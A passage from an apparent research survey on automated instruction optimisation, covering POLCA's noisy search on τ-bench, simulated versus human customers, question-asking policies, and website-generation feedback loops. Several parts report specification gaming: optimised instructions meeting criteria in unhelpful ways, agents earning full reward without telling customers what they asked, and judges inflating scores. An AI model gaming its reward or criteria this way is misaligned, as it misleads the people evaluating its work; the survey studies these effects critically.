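Mistakes in the test also cost money. Researchers spent about $1,000 on τ-bench runs with an agent from the official code, which included a file of worked examples. They had to discard the results after an automated check of the logs showed that some of the examples came from the test tasks.

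### How POLCA copes with noise

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed the search in *POLCA* for noisy scores like these. They point out that GEPA scores each candidate once on its validation tasks and never updates that score. GEPA therefore keeps building on candidates that scored well by luck and may abandon good ones that were unlucky.

In their τ-bench experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash played the agent and the customer and also served as the optimiser model. The policy document stayed the same, and the search wrote additional instructions to go after it. It used the first ten retail tasks. POLCA stores every accepted instruction in a priority queue, a list sorted by average score so far, and repeats these steps:

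1. Draw two of the ten tasks at random.
2. Run the five instructions with the highest averages on both tasks, and update their averages with the results.
3. Have a model called the summariser compare successful and failed conversations from across the queue and write general advice.
4. Give the optimiser model each of the five instructions with its new conversations and the summariser's advice, and ask for an improved version.
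5. Discard new versions that are too similar to an instruction already in the queue or to each other.
6. Run the remaining versions on the same two tasks and add them to the queue.

When an instruction ranks first by luck, the search tests it again, and its average moves towards its true success rate. This produces accurate scores with fewer conversations, because most of them go to instructions that might be the best.

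The filter in step 5 is needed because an optimiser model that keeps receiving similar failures tends to write similar instructions, and testing each one separately would waste conversations. POLCA converts every instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It accepts a new instruction only if the distance between its embedding and that of every accepted instruction is greater than a threshold, ε. This decision doesn't use the scores, so noise in them can't affect it.

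The optimiser model receives only two conversations for each instruction, and either could have failed for an unusual reason. The summariser bases its advice on the whole queue, so the advice is more likely to reflect recurring failures.

When Ren and colleagues removed the filter and the summariser, the search did worse, and adding either one improved it. The value of ε mattered little within a reasonable range. With a very large ε, the search improved faster at first but ended with lower scores, because the filter rejected instructions that were meaningfully different.

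They also tried to predict scores from the embeddings, using five simple statistical models trained on the results so far. Choosing instructions by these predictions worked less well than choosing by average score, but PROMST's score predictor had helped its search find better instructions in fewer generations. This may be because PROMST's predictor learned from partial credit for sub-goals, while POLCA's models learned from individual pass-or-fail results.

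Re-scoring protects against lucky candidates better than against unlucky ones. A new instruction with a true success rate of 50% fails its first two conversations a quarter of the time. Its average is then zero, and it probably won't reach the top five again. As written, the algorithm also returns the instruction with the highest average, however few tests it has had, so an instruction from the last round could win by passing its only two conversations. Requiring a minimum number of tests before the final choice would prevent this.

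### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Ren and colleagues prove that a simplified version of POLCA converges to near-optimal instructions. This version tests one instruction per round and proposes one new one. It chooses the instruction with the highest value of

average score + 2σ · √(log n / T)

where n is the total number of rounds, T is the number of times the search has scored the instruction, and σ measures the noise in a single score. As in ProTeGi, the second term favours instructions with few tests, so an unlucky start doesn't rule an instruction out. The version in the experiments leaves this term out.

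Let J(p) be the true average score of instruction p, and let B be an upper limit on J. The proof assumes that whenever J(p) is at most B − γ, the optimiser model has at least a fixed probability δ of proposing an instruction that scores more than γ higher. For example, with B = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the model must have at least a 20% chance of adding more than 10 percentage points to any instruction that scores 90% or less.

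Under this assumption, the expected number of rounds that the search spends on instructions scoring B − γ or less is at most about

(B / (2γδ) + 64σ²N / γ²) · log n

The first part comes from waiting for the optimiser model to propose something better. The second comes from measuring noisy scores, and it disappears if there is no noise. N is the largest number of instructions the filter can let through, so without a filter the second part would be unbounded. Since log n grows much more slowly than n, the search eventually spends nearly all its rounds on instructions within γ of the limit.

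For pass-or-fail scores, σ can be as high as 0.5. With γ = 0.1, the second part of the bound is then 1,600 · log n for each instruction that the filter lets through. When n = 2,000, that is about 12,000 rounds for a single instruction, so the bound is uninformative for a search of this length. The actual search may do much better than the bound.

The convergence result also depends heavily on the assumption, which rules out a search that gets stuck because the target model lacks an ability or because the optimiser model fails to identify the error. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always be realistic. J is the average over the tasks that the search draws from. The retail experiment had ten such tasks, so even perfect convergence would give the best instruction for those ten and not necessarily for any others.

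A second theorem, for searches without noise, compares always revising the latest instruction with always revising the best one so far. If the search needs ten improvements and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, revising the best one takes at most 20 steps on average. Revising the latest can take about 2,000, because in the worst case every failure sends the search back to the beginning. This is a good reason to keep old instructions, but it doesn't distinguish POLCA from methods such as GEPA, which also keep them.

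### Results on the retail tasks

The search used only the first ten retail tasks, which left 105 to test the instructions on new requests. OpenEvolve, one of the methods compared, is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search for computer programs.

| Tasks | Original instruction | OpenEvolve | GEPA | POLCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.557 | 0.575 |
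| 105 other tasks | 0.392 | 0.422 | 0.417 | 0.425 |
| All 115 tasks | 0.389 | 0.418 | 0.429 | 0.439 |

The 13% improvement that Ren and colleagues report for POLCA is the relative gain on all 115 tasks, including the ten it trained on. POLCA gained 22.7 percentage points on the training tasks and 3.3 on the others, about a seventh as much.

The gain of 3.3 points may be real, but the evidence is weak. If each test task was run ten times, as is usual in the paper, there were 1,050 conversations per instruction and the standard error of the difference between two instructions is about two points, so the gain is less than two standard errors. On the new tasks, POLCA leads GEPA by 0.8 points and OpenEvolve by 0.3, which is too little to show that POLCA finds better instructions for new customers. The comparison also covers only the best instruction from each method, and another search with the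 same method might produce a better or worse one.

POLCA's additions to the instruction helped with the ten training tasks, so lucky scoring doesn't explain the gap between those tasks and the others. The figures in the table come from new runs after the search had finished, and POLCA's instruction still scored 0.575 on the training tasks. POLCA's repeated scoring reduces the noise from the agent and the customer, but it can't correct for having only ten tasks. These were also the first ten in the file, not a random sample, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.

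OpenEvolve gained only 2.5 points on the training tasks but 3.0 on the new tasks, where POLCA gained about the same. If higher training scores reflected better general instructions, OpenEvolve should have done much worse than POLCA on the new tasks.

One of POLCA's final instructions combines rules that would help many customers with details left over from the training tasks. It tells the agent to check an order's status before trying to change it, and to collect all the changes before calling the exchange tool, which works only once per order. But it also includes a sample greeting that addresses the customer as Yusuf, and a rule about counting products that includes the detail that ten T-shirt options are currently available. The instruction also mentions tools for searching items and updating email addresses, which the retail agent doesn't have.

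Some of the rules conflict. One allows the customer to change only one order per conversation, while another tells the agent to deal with multiple orders one at a time. The result for a customer with two orders to change could depend on which rule the agent follows. The instruction is also well over a thousand words long, and the agent has to process it at every turn. A gain of about three points may still justify the extra processing for a company with many customers, but someone should first remove the leftovers and contradictions and test the shorter version.

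The search was fairly cheap. Ren and colleagues measured about 31 million tokens for one run of 100 rounds, excluding the conversations between the agent and the customer. That comes to a little over $3 at the 2025 prices Kapoor and colleagues list for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With an expensive model, the conversations cost more than the search. Each round tests up to ten instructions on two tasks, so 100 rounds can take 2,000 conversations, which would cost about $7,200 at Claude Opus 4.1's airline rate.

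POLCA draws two tasks per round, so it could have drawn from a pool of sixty instead of ten without running more tasks per round. That would leave 55 retail tasks for the final test. Each instruction's average would be noisier at first because the tasks would vary more, and the final test would be less precise. But a rule that helped only Yusuf would affect the score much less.

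## Conversations with users: simulated customers and missing information

Real customers can't repeat a request for every draft instruction, so searches like POLCA's use simulated ones. Both kinds of customer affect the result in ways that a fixed question doesn't. Their opening request usually leaves out something the agent needs, such as a reservation number or a budget. They also react to the agent, so an instruction that changes what the agent asks will change how the customer answers. For example, if the agent asks for five details in one message, the customer may give only two.

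### A 91% success rate without the customer

Researchers can avoid these problems by taking the customer out of the test. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, did this on τ-bench to test a model that they had trained to write instructions. Their optimiser model is the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the target model is the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training repeats three steps:

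1. The small model writes several candidate instructions.
2. The larger model, whose weights stay fixed, works on a sample of tasks under each one.
3. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA competed with on question answering, updates the small model's weights according to the results.

The training maximises

E[R(p, x)] − α · D(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the score on task x under instruction p, and π is the small model's current probability distribution over instructions. D measures how far π has moved from the original distribution π₀, and α sets the penalty for moving. In principle the trained model could write a new instruction for each kind of task, but Sayana and colleagues mainly used it to find one good instruction per task type. On two reasoning tasks, training needed only about half as many steps when the small model also received written criticism of earlier instructions. The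 τ-bench experiments left this criticism out.

| Domain | Original instruction | GEPA | Trained instruction writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| Airline | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

The rise "from 74% to 91%" in the paper's abstract therefore refers only to the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, which are closer to booking, the method led GEPA by only four points. The retail lead may also be less reliable than it looks. The three retail percentages match 17, 19 and 21 successes out of 23, and 23 is a fifth of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. If the test set had 23 tasks, the method beat GEPA by two tasks.

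In the original version of one task, a customer asks when an air purifier will arrive and wants to cancel it if it hasn't shipped. The customer's script contains no order number, so the agent has to find the order. In the version without a customer, the agent receives one message with the user ID, the order number and what to do if the first choice isn't possible. The request also changed to cancelling the whole order, whereas the original customer would accept the cheapest air purifier as a substitute.

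The result is good evidence that a better instruction can help when the request is clear and the agent has to choose tools, call them in the right order and follow the company's policy. The agent still failed one airline task in six, even though it had all the information it needed from the customer. The result doesn't show whether the instruction would help an agent find out which of two trips a customer means, or cope when the customer changes their mind.

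### People in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested the opposite change. They kept τ-bench's tasks and used GPT-5.2 as the agent, but had 451 people play the customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, though luck probably contributed to that figure because it is the highest of many. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the customer's script, not to greater realism.

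People wrote much shorter messages than the simulators. About 29% of their turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite expressions appeared in 15% of their turns and 49% of GPT-4o's. In one return task, a participant gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, gave details before the agent asked for them, and took three turns. When an agent opened the wrong reservation, a participant repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

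To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's rate M for each behaviour with the human rate H:

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates score 100. For short messages, GPT-4o's rate of 1%, compared with 29% for people, scores about 7. The overall index combines these scores with measures of whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated customers and with people, and whether both rate it similarly. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

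A simulator's errors harm a search when they differ between instructions. If the simulator raised every instruction's success rate by ten points, it would do little harm, because the ranking would stay the same. But suppose one instruction makes the agent confirm which reservation the customer means, and another makes it go ahead at once. If the simulated customer always states the reservation clearly, confirming only makes the conversation longer, so the search may drop the instruction that real customers need. Zhou and colleagues did not compare instructions, so we don't know how often this happens.

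The study also raises doubts about the score. Participants judged 71% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and about a third of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgement is clearly right, because customers can't see the database and may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, and some of τ-bench's answer keys are wrong. Even so, an instruction that raises the benchmark score may do little for customers' satisfaction.

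The participants were paid to play a role. They lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their main language. Someone acting out a stranger's trip may forget a detail that a real traveller would know, so some failures may have come from the role-play rather than the agent. The researchers used GPT-5 to filter out poor-quality conversations. In a sample of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

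### Less cooperative simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the simulator to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, they prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors.

| Behaviour | People | Default simulator | With the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
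| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The prompt made the simulator less polite, but also made it express uncertainty twice as often as people did. The simulator's score on the realism index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to search for better customer prompts automatically. This is also a form of instruction optimisation, except that the target model plays the customer. A program writes several personas for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a customer worried about privacy. Each persona is a text that goes into the simulator's prompt and changes how the customer communicates but not what they want. An optimiser model repeatedly edits the program to raise

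λ · H + (1 − λ) · C

H is the average probability, according to a trained classifier, that a conversation involved a real person. The classifier uses 19 features of the customer's messages, such as their length and how often the customer objects. C measures how well the personas cover the range of behaviour in real conversations. Without C, the search could settle on a single convincing type of angry customer. For τ²-bench, the real conversations came from the study by Zhou and colleagues. The weight λ decreases during the search, so variety counts more later.

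The search replaced general traits such as "terse" with specific behaviour, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. On the retail tasks, H was 0.11 for the default simulator, 0.78 for the new one and 0.95 for real people. Because the search was maximising H, a test with human judges is more convincing. Sixteen people read 87 retail conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the new simulator to be human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and the default simulator 46.5%.

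The researchers then tested whether agents benefit from practising on these customers. They trained the weights of two copies of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on successful conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the default simulator, and the other from an equally large mixture that included the new personas. Thirty-six people then held 239 live chats with the two agents.

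| Measure | Default simulator only | With the new personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Chats with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The researchers report a relative improvement of 23%, which is a difference of 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were split about equally, the standard error of that difference is about six points, so the raw rates are weak evidence that the second agent succeeded more often. A comparison that adjusted for the task was more favourable, giving the second agent about twice the odds of success. The second agent also talked slightly more and used its tools less, which would make sense if it had learned to check what the customer wanted before acting.

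Training changed these agents' weights rather than their instructions. An instruction search could use the same personas to score candidates, but the extra variation would require more conversations.

### Optimising when and how the agent asks

Communication Policy Evolution (CPE) optimises the part of an instruction about asking the user questions. In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the agent a vague request, such as "I need to cancel a booking", while a simulated user has the full details. The agent can ask a question in plain text or generate a web form.

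They measured how much the missing information lowered the scores of four models on SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs to fix. Agents were scored on how similar their code changes were to the correct ones. Scores were 2.3 to 10.6 times as high when the agent had all the details at the start as when it had to ask for them. However, the details included the file and function to change, which many people reporting a bug wouldn't know.

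Each simulated user follows one of four rules. One answers only simple questions, another answers only multiple-choice questions, a third refuses messages with more than one question, and the last wants at least three questions. The best way to ask depended on the user. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the airline agent, text questions worked best for the user who answers only simple questions, and forms worked best for the user who refuses messages with more than one question.

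CPE starts from an instruction that allows both text and forms, and repeats this cycle:

1. Run the agent on a batch of 5 to 20 conversations.
2. Show the optimiser model, which is the same model as the agent, the scores, the current instruction and up to five excerpts containing only the agent's questions and the user's replies. It may also receive the results of earlier edits and the full details of each task.
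3. Have it propose an edit. On SWE-bench it can rewrite the guidance and the worked examples, but on the other tests it can only add text at the end. It can't change the tools.
4. Run the new version on the same batch and discard it if the success rate doesn't rise.
5. If it does rise, run the new version on a separate validation set and save it as the best so far only if it also beats the previous best there.

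The excerpts make credit assignment easier when the problem is a badly phrased question. They help less when the agent asked a good question but then called the wrong tool, because they don't include the tool call.

The table compares the final instruction with the starting one and with the best of three options before optimisation: text only, forms only or both. TravelGym, a travel-planning test, is scored out of 2.4, and the other scores are out of 1.

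| Test | Agent | Simulated user | Start | Best option before CPE | After CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.300 |
| τ²-bench airline | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | 0.405 | 0.425 | 0.430 |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.340 | 0.375 | 0.380 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.235 |
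| WebArena | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| TravelGym | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | 1.233 | 1.437 | 1.533 |
| TravelGym | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.906 | 1.013 | 1.113 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.214 |

On the airline tasks, CPE gained between zero and four points over its starting instruction. With GPT-5-mini, it finished half a point ahead of the better single option, or one conversation in 200, which is far smaller than the noise. The gains on the other tests are larger and more likely to be real.

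Even these gains may not carry over fully to new tasks. The airline scores are consistent with a test on all 200 conversations, including those the search had used. Ma and colleagues also applied CPE mainly where the starting instruction had done worse than text or forms alone. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck, so we expect them to rise on a second run even without a better instruction.

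The simulated users were unrealistic in two ways. The agent's prompt stated the user's rule, for example that the user answers only multiple-choice questions, so the agent didn't have to work it out. In the airline tests, the simulated customer also knew the exact conditions for success and could reveal them if the agent got stuck, so an instruction to keep asking could raise the score by extracting information that no real customer has.

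Much of the resulting advice is still sensible. The instructions tell the agent to look up what it can before asking, and to request a single fact in text but several with a form. Two of the four airline instructions tell it to stop asking after two replies of "I don't know" and either offer other options or transfer the customer to a person. These rules limit how much the agent asks, which makes sense for a search that rewards only completed tasks. In one airline setting, the agent respected the user's preference in 52% of successful conversations, down from 61%.

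### Questioning the user first

Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Asking Questions the Right Way* that a search over wording can't supply missing information. It can rephrase a request for a holiday plan, but it can't discover a budget that the traveller never mentioned. It also needs many similar tasks and a way to score results automatically, which one person with one unusual project doesn't provide.

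Their system, PAWNI, questions the user before any work starts. It searches the web for advice on the type of task, compares the request with a list of 18 elements such as the goal, constraints and output format, and asks multiple-choice questions about what is missing. It then writes a detailed request, drafts an answer to it, and has four models criticise the draft to find remaining gaps. This produces a fuller description of one task rather than an instruction to reuse on others.

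Four people tested PAWNI on complex tasks, including a 30-day trip to Europe and a university course on quantum computing. Each did a task with an ordinary chatbot, then repeated it with PAWNI two days later.

| Average | Chatbot alone | With PAWNI |
|---|---|---|
| Elements present in the request, out of ten | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Messages to the chatbot | 6.3 | 1 |
| User's rating of the output, out of seven | 4.0 | 6.5 |
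| Total time | 44 minutes | 46.5 minutes |

The single message in the second column leaves out the conversation with PAWNI, which presented 36 questions on average, and this is why the participants saved no time overall. The questions did uncover problems. For example, the person planning the European trip had set an impossible constraint, which took two of PAWNI's five rounds of questions to resolve.

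Sankar and colleagues call the study exploratory, and four people are too few to estimate the size of any benefit. They argue that the fixed order makes the test conservative, because participants already knew the task on the second day. But this familiarity may have helped PAWNI, since people who have already seen one disappointing plan can better say what they want. The completeness measure also favours a system that works through a similar checklist.

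Thirty-six questions may be reasonable before someone designs a course, but few customers would answer that many to change a flight. A booking agent can look up much of what it needs, and CPE's instructions tell it to do that first. The two approaches could be combined by using an instruction search to find which questions are worth asking across many customers, then having each customer answer them.

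### Training the weights on conversations

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to hold these conversations by changing its weights. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen3 models on about 2,000 synthetic examples of tool use. The models then practised on τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, and received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Eight attempts per task over 25 passes through the data made about 33,000 conversations, compared with at most 2,000 in POLCA's search.

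The 32-billion-parameter model scored 67.3% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, 45.4% on its airline tasks and 28.3% on its telecom tasks. The model had practised on earlier versions of the retail and airline domains, so the telecom score best indicates how well the training carries over to new domains.

Training the weights doesn't avoid the problems with simulated customers. GPT-4o, which wrote almost no short messages in the comparison with people, played the customer throughout. Zhao and colleagues also removed τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items are in stock, because the requirement made correct tool use harder to learn. An agent could therefore earn full reward by changing the database correctly, even if it didn't give the customer the information they had asked for.

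## Website design: improving a page and improving the instruction

A booking agent can ask a traveller for a reservation number, but a client often can't describe the website they want until they see a draft. Suppose a physiotherapy clinic asks a model for a site with its opening hours, a staff page and a form for requesting appointments. The first draft has all three. The owner tries it and replies that the form does nothing when she presses the button, and that the page looks busy and should feel calmer.

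The model repairs the form, removes most of the colours and puts more space between the sections. In the second round, the owner finds the new look tidy but a little cold. She has remembered that patients always ask where to park, so she also wants a map. The link to the staff page has disappeared too.

A program can fill in the form, check that the request arrives and click the link, but it can't test whether the page feels calm. It could count colours or measure empty space, but the second draft did well on both and the owner still wasn't satisfied.

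The comments also differ in how far they apply to other sites. "Submit every form once before finishing" would help any client whose site has a form. A parking map helps only businesses that people visit, and fewer colours could spoil a toy shop's site. An optimiser model that reads only this conversation has little evidence about which comments to turn into general rules.

### Why most systems revise the page

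Nearly all research on website generation improves the current client's page without changing the reusable instruction. This suits a task whose goals emerge during the work. The owner remembered the parking problem only after seeing a draft, and no wording of the original instruction could have provided that information.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Diffusion*, also start from the observation that a short prompt and a rough sketch leave gaps, and that filling them all in one step tends to give a coarse result. Their system writes a specification, builds the page, then suggests improvements to its own code and rebuilds the page four times. Thirteen junior researchers and designers used it to make 47 personal web pages. In interviews, they said they liked it, but the study didn't measure whether the fourth revision was better than the first.

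*CriSPO* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses comments on a model's outputs to improve the instruction. A model compares a batch of outputs with reference texts, chooses the aspects that matter (such as length, style or precision), and suggests a change to the instruction for each fault. An optimiser model then writes a new instruction from the best earlier instructions, their scores and these suggestions. On four summarisation datasets with Claude 3 Sonnet, the average overlap with the reference summaries was 46.8, compared with 42.2 for OPRO.

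CriSPO can also add a second goal by keeping the finished instruction fixed and optimising a suffix, ordering candidates by their average rank on both measures. That could suit a website, which has to work and look good. But He and colleagues tested CriSPO only on summarisation and question answering, where reference answers exist, and the clinic has no reference website.

### Ten requests for the same site

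*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 conversations about websites, each with ten successive requests for functions or design changes. A simulated client adapts each request to the current state of the site and expresses it in text or as a drawing on a screenshot. Simulated clients have the same realism problems as simulated customers. At the end, an agent operates the site in a browser and checks it against test cases. The benchmark has 3,676 test cases, most of which people corrected by hand.

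In one conversation, the client asks for a "Like" button on every comment, and the test is whether clicking it raises the count by one. Design requests also become concrete checks, such as whether badges for different statuses look distinct, but this leaves out requests for something "calmer". For a separate usability score, one model tries to use two sites and another compares them. This score matched human judgements 69% of the time, compared with 80% for the test cases.

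The most distinctive failure was forgetting, in which a later change destroys something that worked. Wu and colleagues measure it as

forgetting rate = 1 − (earlier features that work at the end) / (earlier features that worked when first built)

If 40 checks pass when the model first builds the features and 32 of them still pass after the last request, the rate is 20%, the share of passing checks that later fail. With text requests, this rate ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46.9% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

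Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 57.2% of the tests when given all ten requests at once and 75.0% when given them one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate fell from 77.5% to 45.5% with the same change. An instruction search that scores only first drafts could therefore select an instruction that works poorly for a site that a client will revise ten times.

Scores also depended heavily on how much the client said. These are GPT-4o's results, with the same number of turns in each row:

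| Simulated client | Tests passed | Usability: wins against reference sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gives detailed requests | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Answers questions but volunteers nothing | 23.9% | 31.0% |
| Says very little and chooses between options | 16.4% | 21.0% |

Wu and colleagues reduced forgetting with AceCoder, a method in which an agent opens the site after every turn and checks all the requests so far. The model then rebuilds the site using the request and the faults the agent found. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 56.0% to 65.3%, and its forgetting rate fell from 21.4% to 0.4%. When the agent checked only the latest request, the forgetting rate was still 16.1%. With drawn requests, the forgetting rate fell only from 8.0% to 7.2%, because the checking agent had trouble interpreting the drawings too.

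AceCoder's harness rechecks every earlier request after each change. That sounds like a good rule for a reusable instruction, but AceCoder's results don't show whether the written rule would help without the harness.

### Feedback from screenshots and working forms

In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) automated the comments a client would make on a page's appearance. After a model writes a page, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) examines a screenshot and lists problems with layout, spacing and style. The model that wrote the page uses this list and the code to recommend specific changes, then revises the page.

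The researchers ran three such cycles on 600 requests people had sent to WebDev Arena, a site for comparing AI-built web pages. A vision-language model graded each page out of ten for appearance, code quality and how well it met the request.

| Version | Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.24 | 7.44 | 7.58 |
| Revised without a critique | 5.32 | not tested | not tested |
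| After one cycle | 5.56 | 7.71 | 7.96 |
| After three cycles | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.05 |
| Highest-scoring version | 6.17 | 8.16 | 8.40 |

The first cycle raised the Qwen model's score by 6.2%, while asking the model to improve its code without a critique raised it by only 1.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the critique, which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, helped to write. Sonnet also improved its own pages, by 6.1% after three cycles.

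The paper's headline figure of 17.8% is for the highest-scoring version of each page. The same judge picks that version and supplies its score, so lucky grades inflate the result, just as they inflate the winning instruction's validation score in a search. The 8.7% gain after three cycles isn't inflated in this way. The judge also matches human taste only roughly. On 200 pairs of pages where people had a clear preference, it agreed with them on 69.5%, disagreed on 22% and gave equal scores on the rest.

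Three cycles raised the Qwen model's total from about 2,600 tokens per page to 45,800. Testing 20 candidate instructions on 50 requests would use about 2.6 million tokens for first drafts alone, but 46 million with three cycles per page. This is another reason to improve one page at a time.

A screenshot can show that the clinic's page is crowded, but not that its form is broken. Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *WebGen-Agent*, use both kinds of feedback:

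1. The coding model writes or edits the site, and the system starts it. Any error message goes back to the model.
2. A vision-language model scores a screenshot and suggests changes to the appearance.
3. Once the appearance is good enough, an agent clicks through the site, tests the requested functions, scores them and suggests repairs.
4. The cycle repeats until the site passes or reaches 20 rounds. The system then restores the version with the best function score, using appearance to break ties.

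Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.9% with WebGen-Agent and 26.4% with the earlier system Bolt.diy on WebGen-Bench, which has 101 requests and 647 tests. The same vision-language model both ran the final function tests and gave feedback while WebGen-Agent built the sites, so some of the gain may come from fitting the sites to that model's judgments.

Lu and colleagues also used the scores to train the coding model's weights. The reward for each step is its appearance score plus its function score. The model makes five attempts at each site, and training reinforces the steps that score above the average of all steps in those attempts. The model therefore learns from every version of the site, whereas a planning agent often gets one score for thirty steps. However, a step that only prepares for later work, such as creating a database for appointments, may get a low reward, because it is not based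 on what happens afterwards.

A Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 12.4% before training, 38.9% after imitating about 700 runs by a stronger model, and 45.4% after the step-level training. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement. Neither stage produced an instruction that a developer could read or reuse with another model.

### Optimising an instruction without a numeric score

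People also differ in how they want a task done, as Chen and colleagues noted when they introduced PROMST. PROMST could subtract a penalty for collisions because a program can count them, but it can't count calmness. The clinic's owner would find it easier to choose the better of two pages than to rate each one, and if she rated one page 6 and another 7, it would be hard to know what the difference meant.

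A search can use such choices by assuming that each instruction has a hidden value u, which represents how much the person likes the results it tends to produce. The probability that they prefer the result of instruction a to that of instruction b is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability is 50% if the values are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2. The formula allows for inconsistent choices and for an instruction that sometimes produces a bad page. It also assumes that a single scale explains all the choices, which is doubtful if they come from clients with different tastes.

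*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) builds a search on this model. A language model first writes a pool of candidate instructions. A small neural network learns to predict their values from all the choices so far, using the same loss function that Optimas uses to rank a module's outputs. For the next comparison, the search pairs the instruction with the highest predicted value with another whose predicted value is high or very uncertain. Choosing pairs at random worked much worse.

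Lin and colleagues tested the method on 30 short instruction-induction tasks, on prompts for four image scenes, and on choosing between chatbot replies, but not on websites. No people made the choices. For the short tasks, a program simulated the choices from each instruction's accuracy. When the task was to pick the larger of two animals, the search began with "choose the second animal in each pair", which scored 0.30, and reached a perfect score after 120 comparisons.

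For the images, the researchers picked one prompt as the hidden favourite and scored the others by how closely their images resembled the favourite's. This assumes that the user has a picture in mind from the start. The clinic's owner didn't, and her preferences changed when she saw the second draft.

More recent methods replace the person with a model. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), a judge model receives the outputs of two instructions and a description of what counts as good, but not the instructions themselves. It picks a winner and explains what was wrong with the loser. An optimiser model rewrites the losing instruction, and the new version joins the pool.

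Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on nine reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and on 148 difficult requests with precise formatting rules. On the nine tasks, it averaged 87.5% when the judge had the correct answers, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%), and 83.9% when it didn't. Without the answers, adding examples didn't improve results on a task about ambiguous pronouns, probably because the judge couldn't identify which outputs were right. A judge could have the same problem with the clinic's website if it can't identify what the owner means by "calm".

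Some of the new instructions satisfied the criteria in unhelpful ways. One request required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. A model flagged such behaviour in 86% of TextGrad's instructions and 37% of PrefPO's, though it also flagged 13% of the original requests. In web design, optimising an instruction to produce calm pages might similarly lead to one that bans photographs.

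Singhal and colleagues say that future work should include more open-ended tasks. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) comes closer to visual design with an example in which a model compares two drawings of a unicorn and explains its choice. But the explanation guides edits to the drawing's code, so this example too improves one output rather than the instruction.

### Whether taste carries over to the next design

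An instruction about taste is useful only if the same preferences apply to later designs. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. On average, two people agreed on 62% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and was 54% to 57% for media players and login screens.

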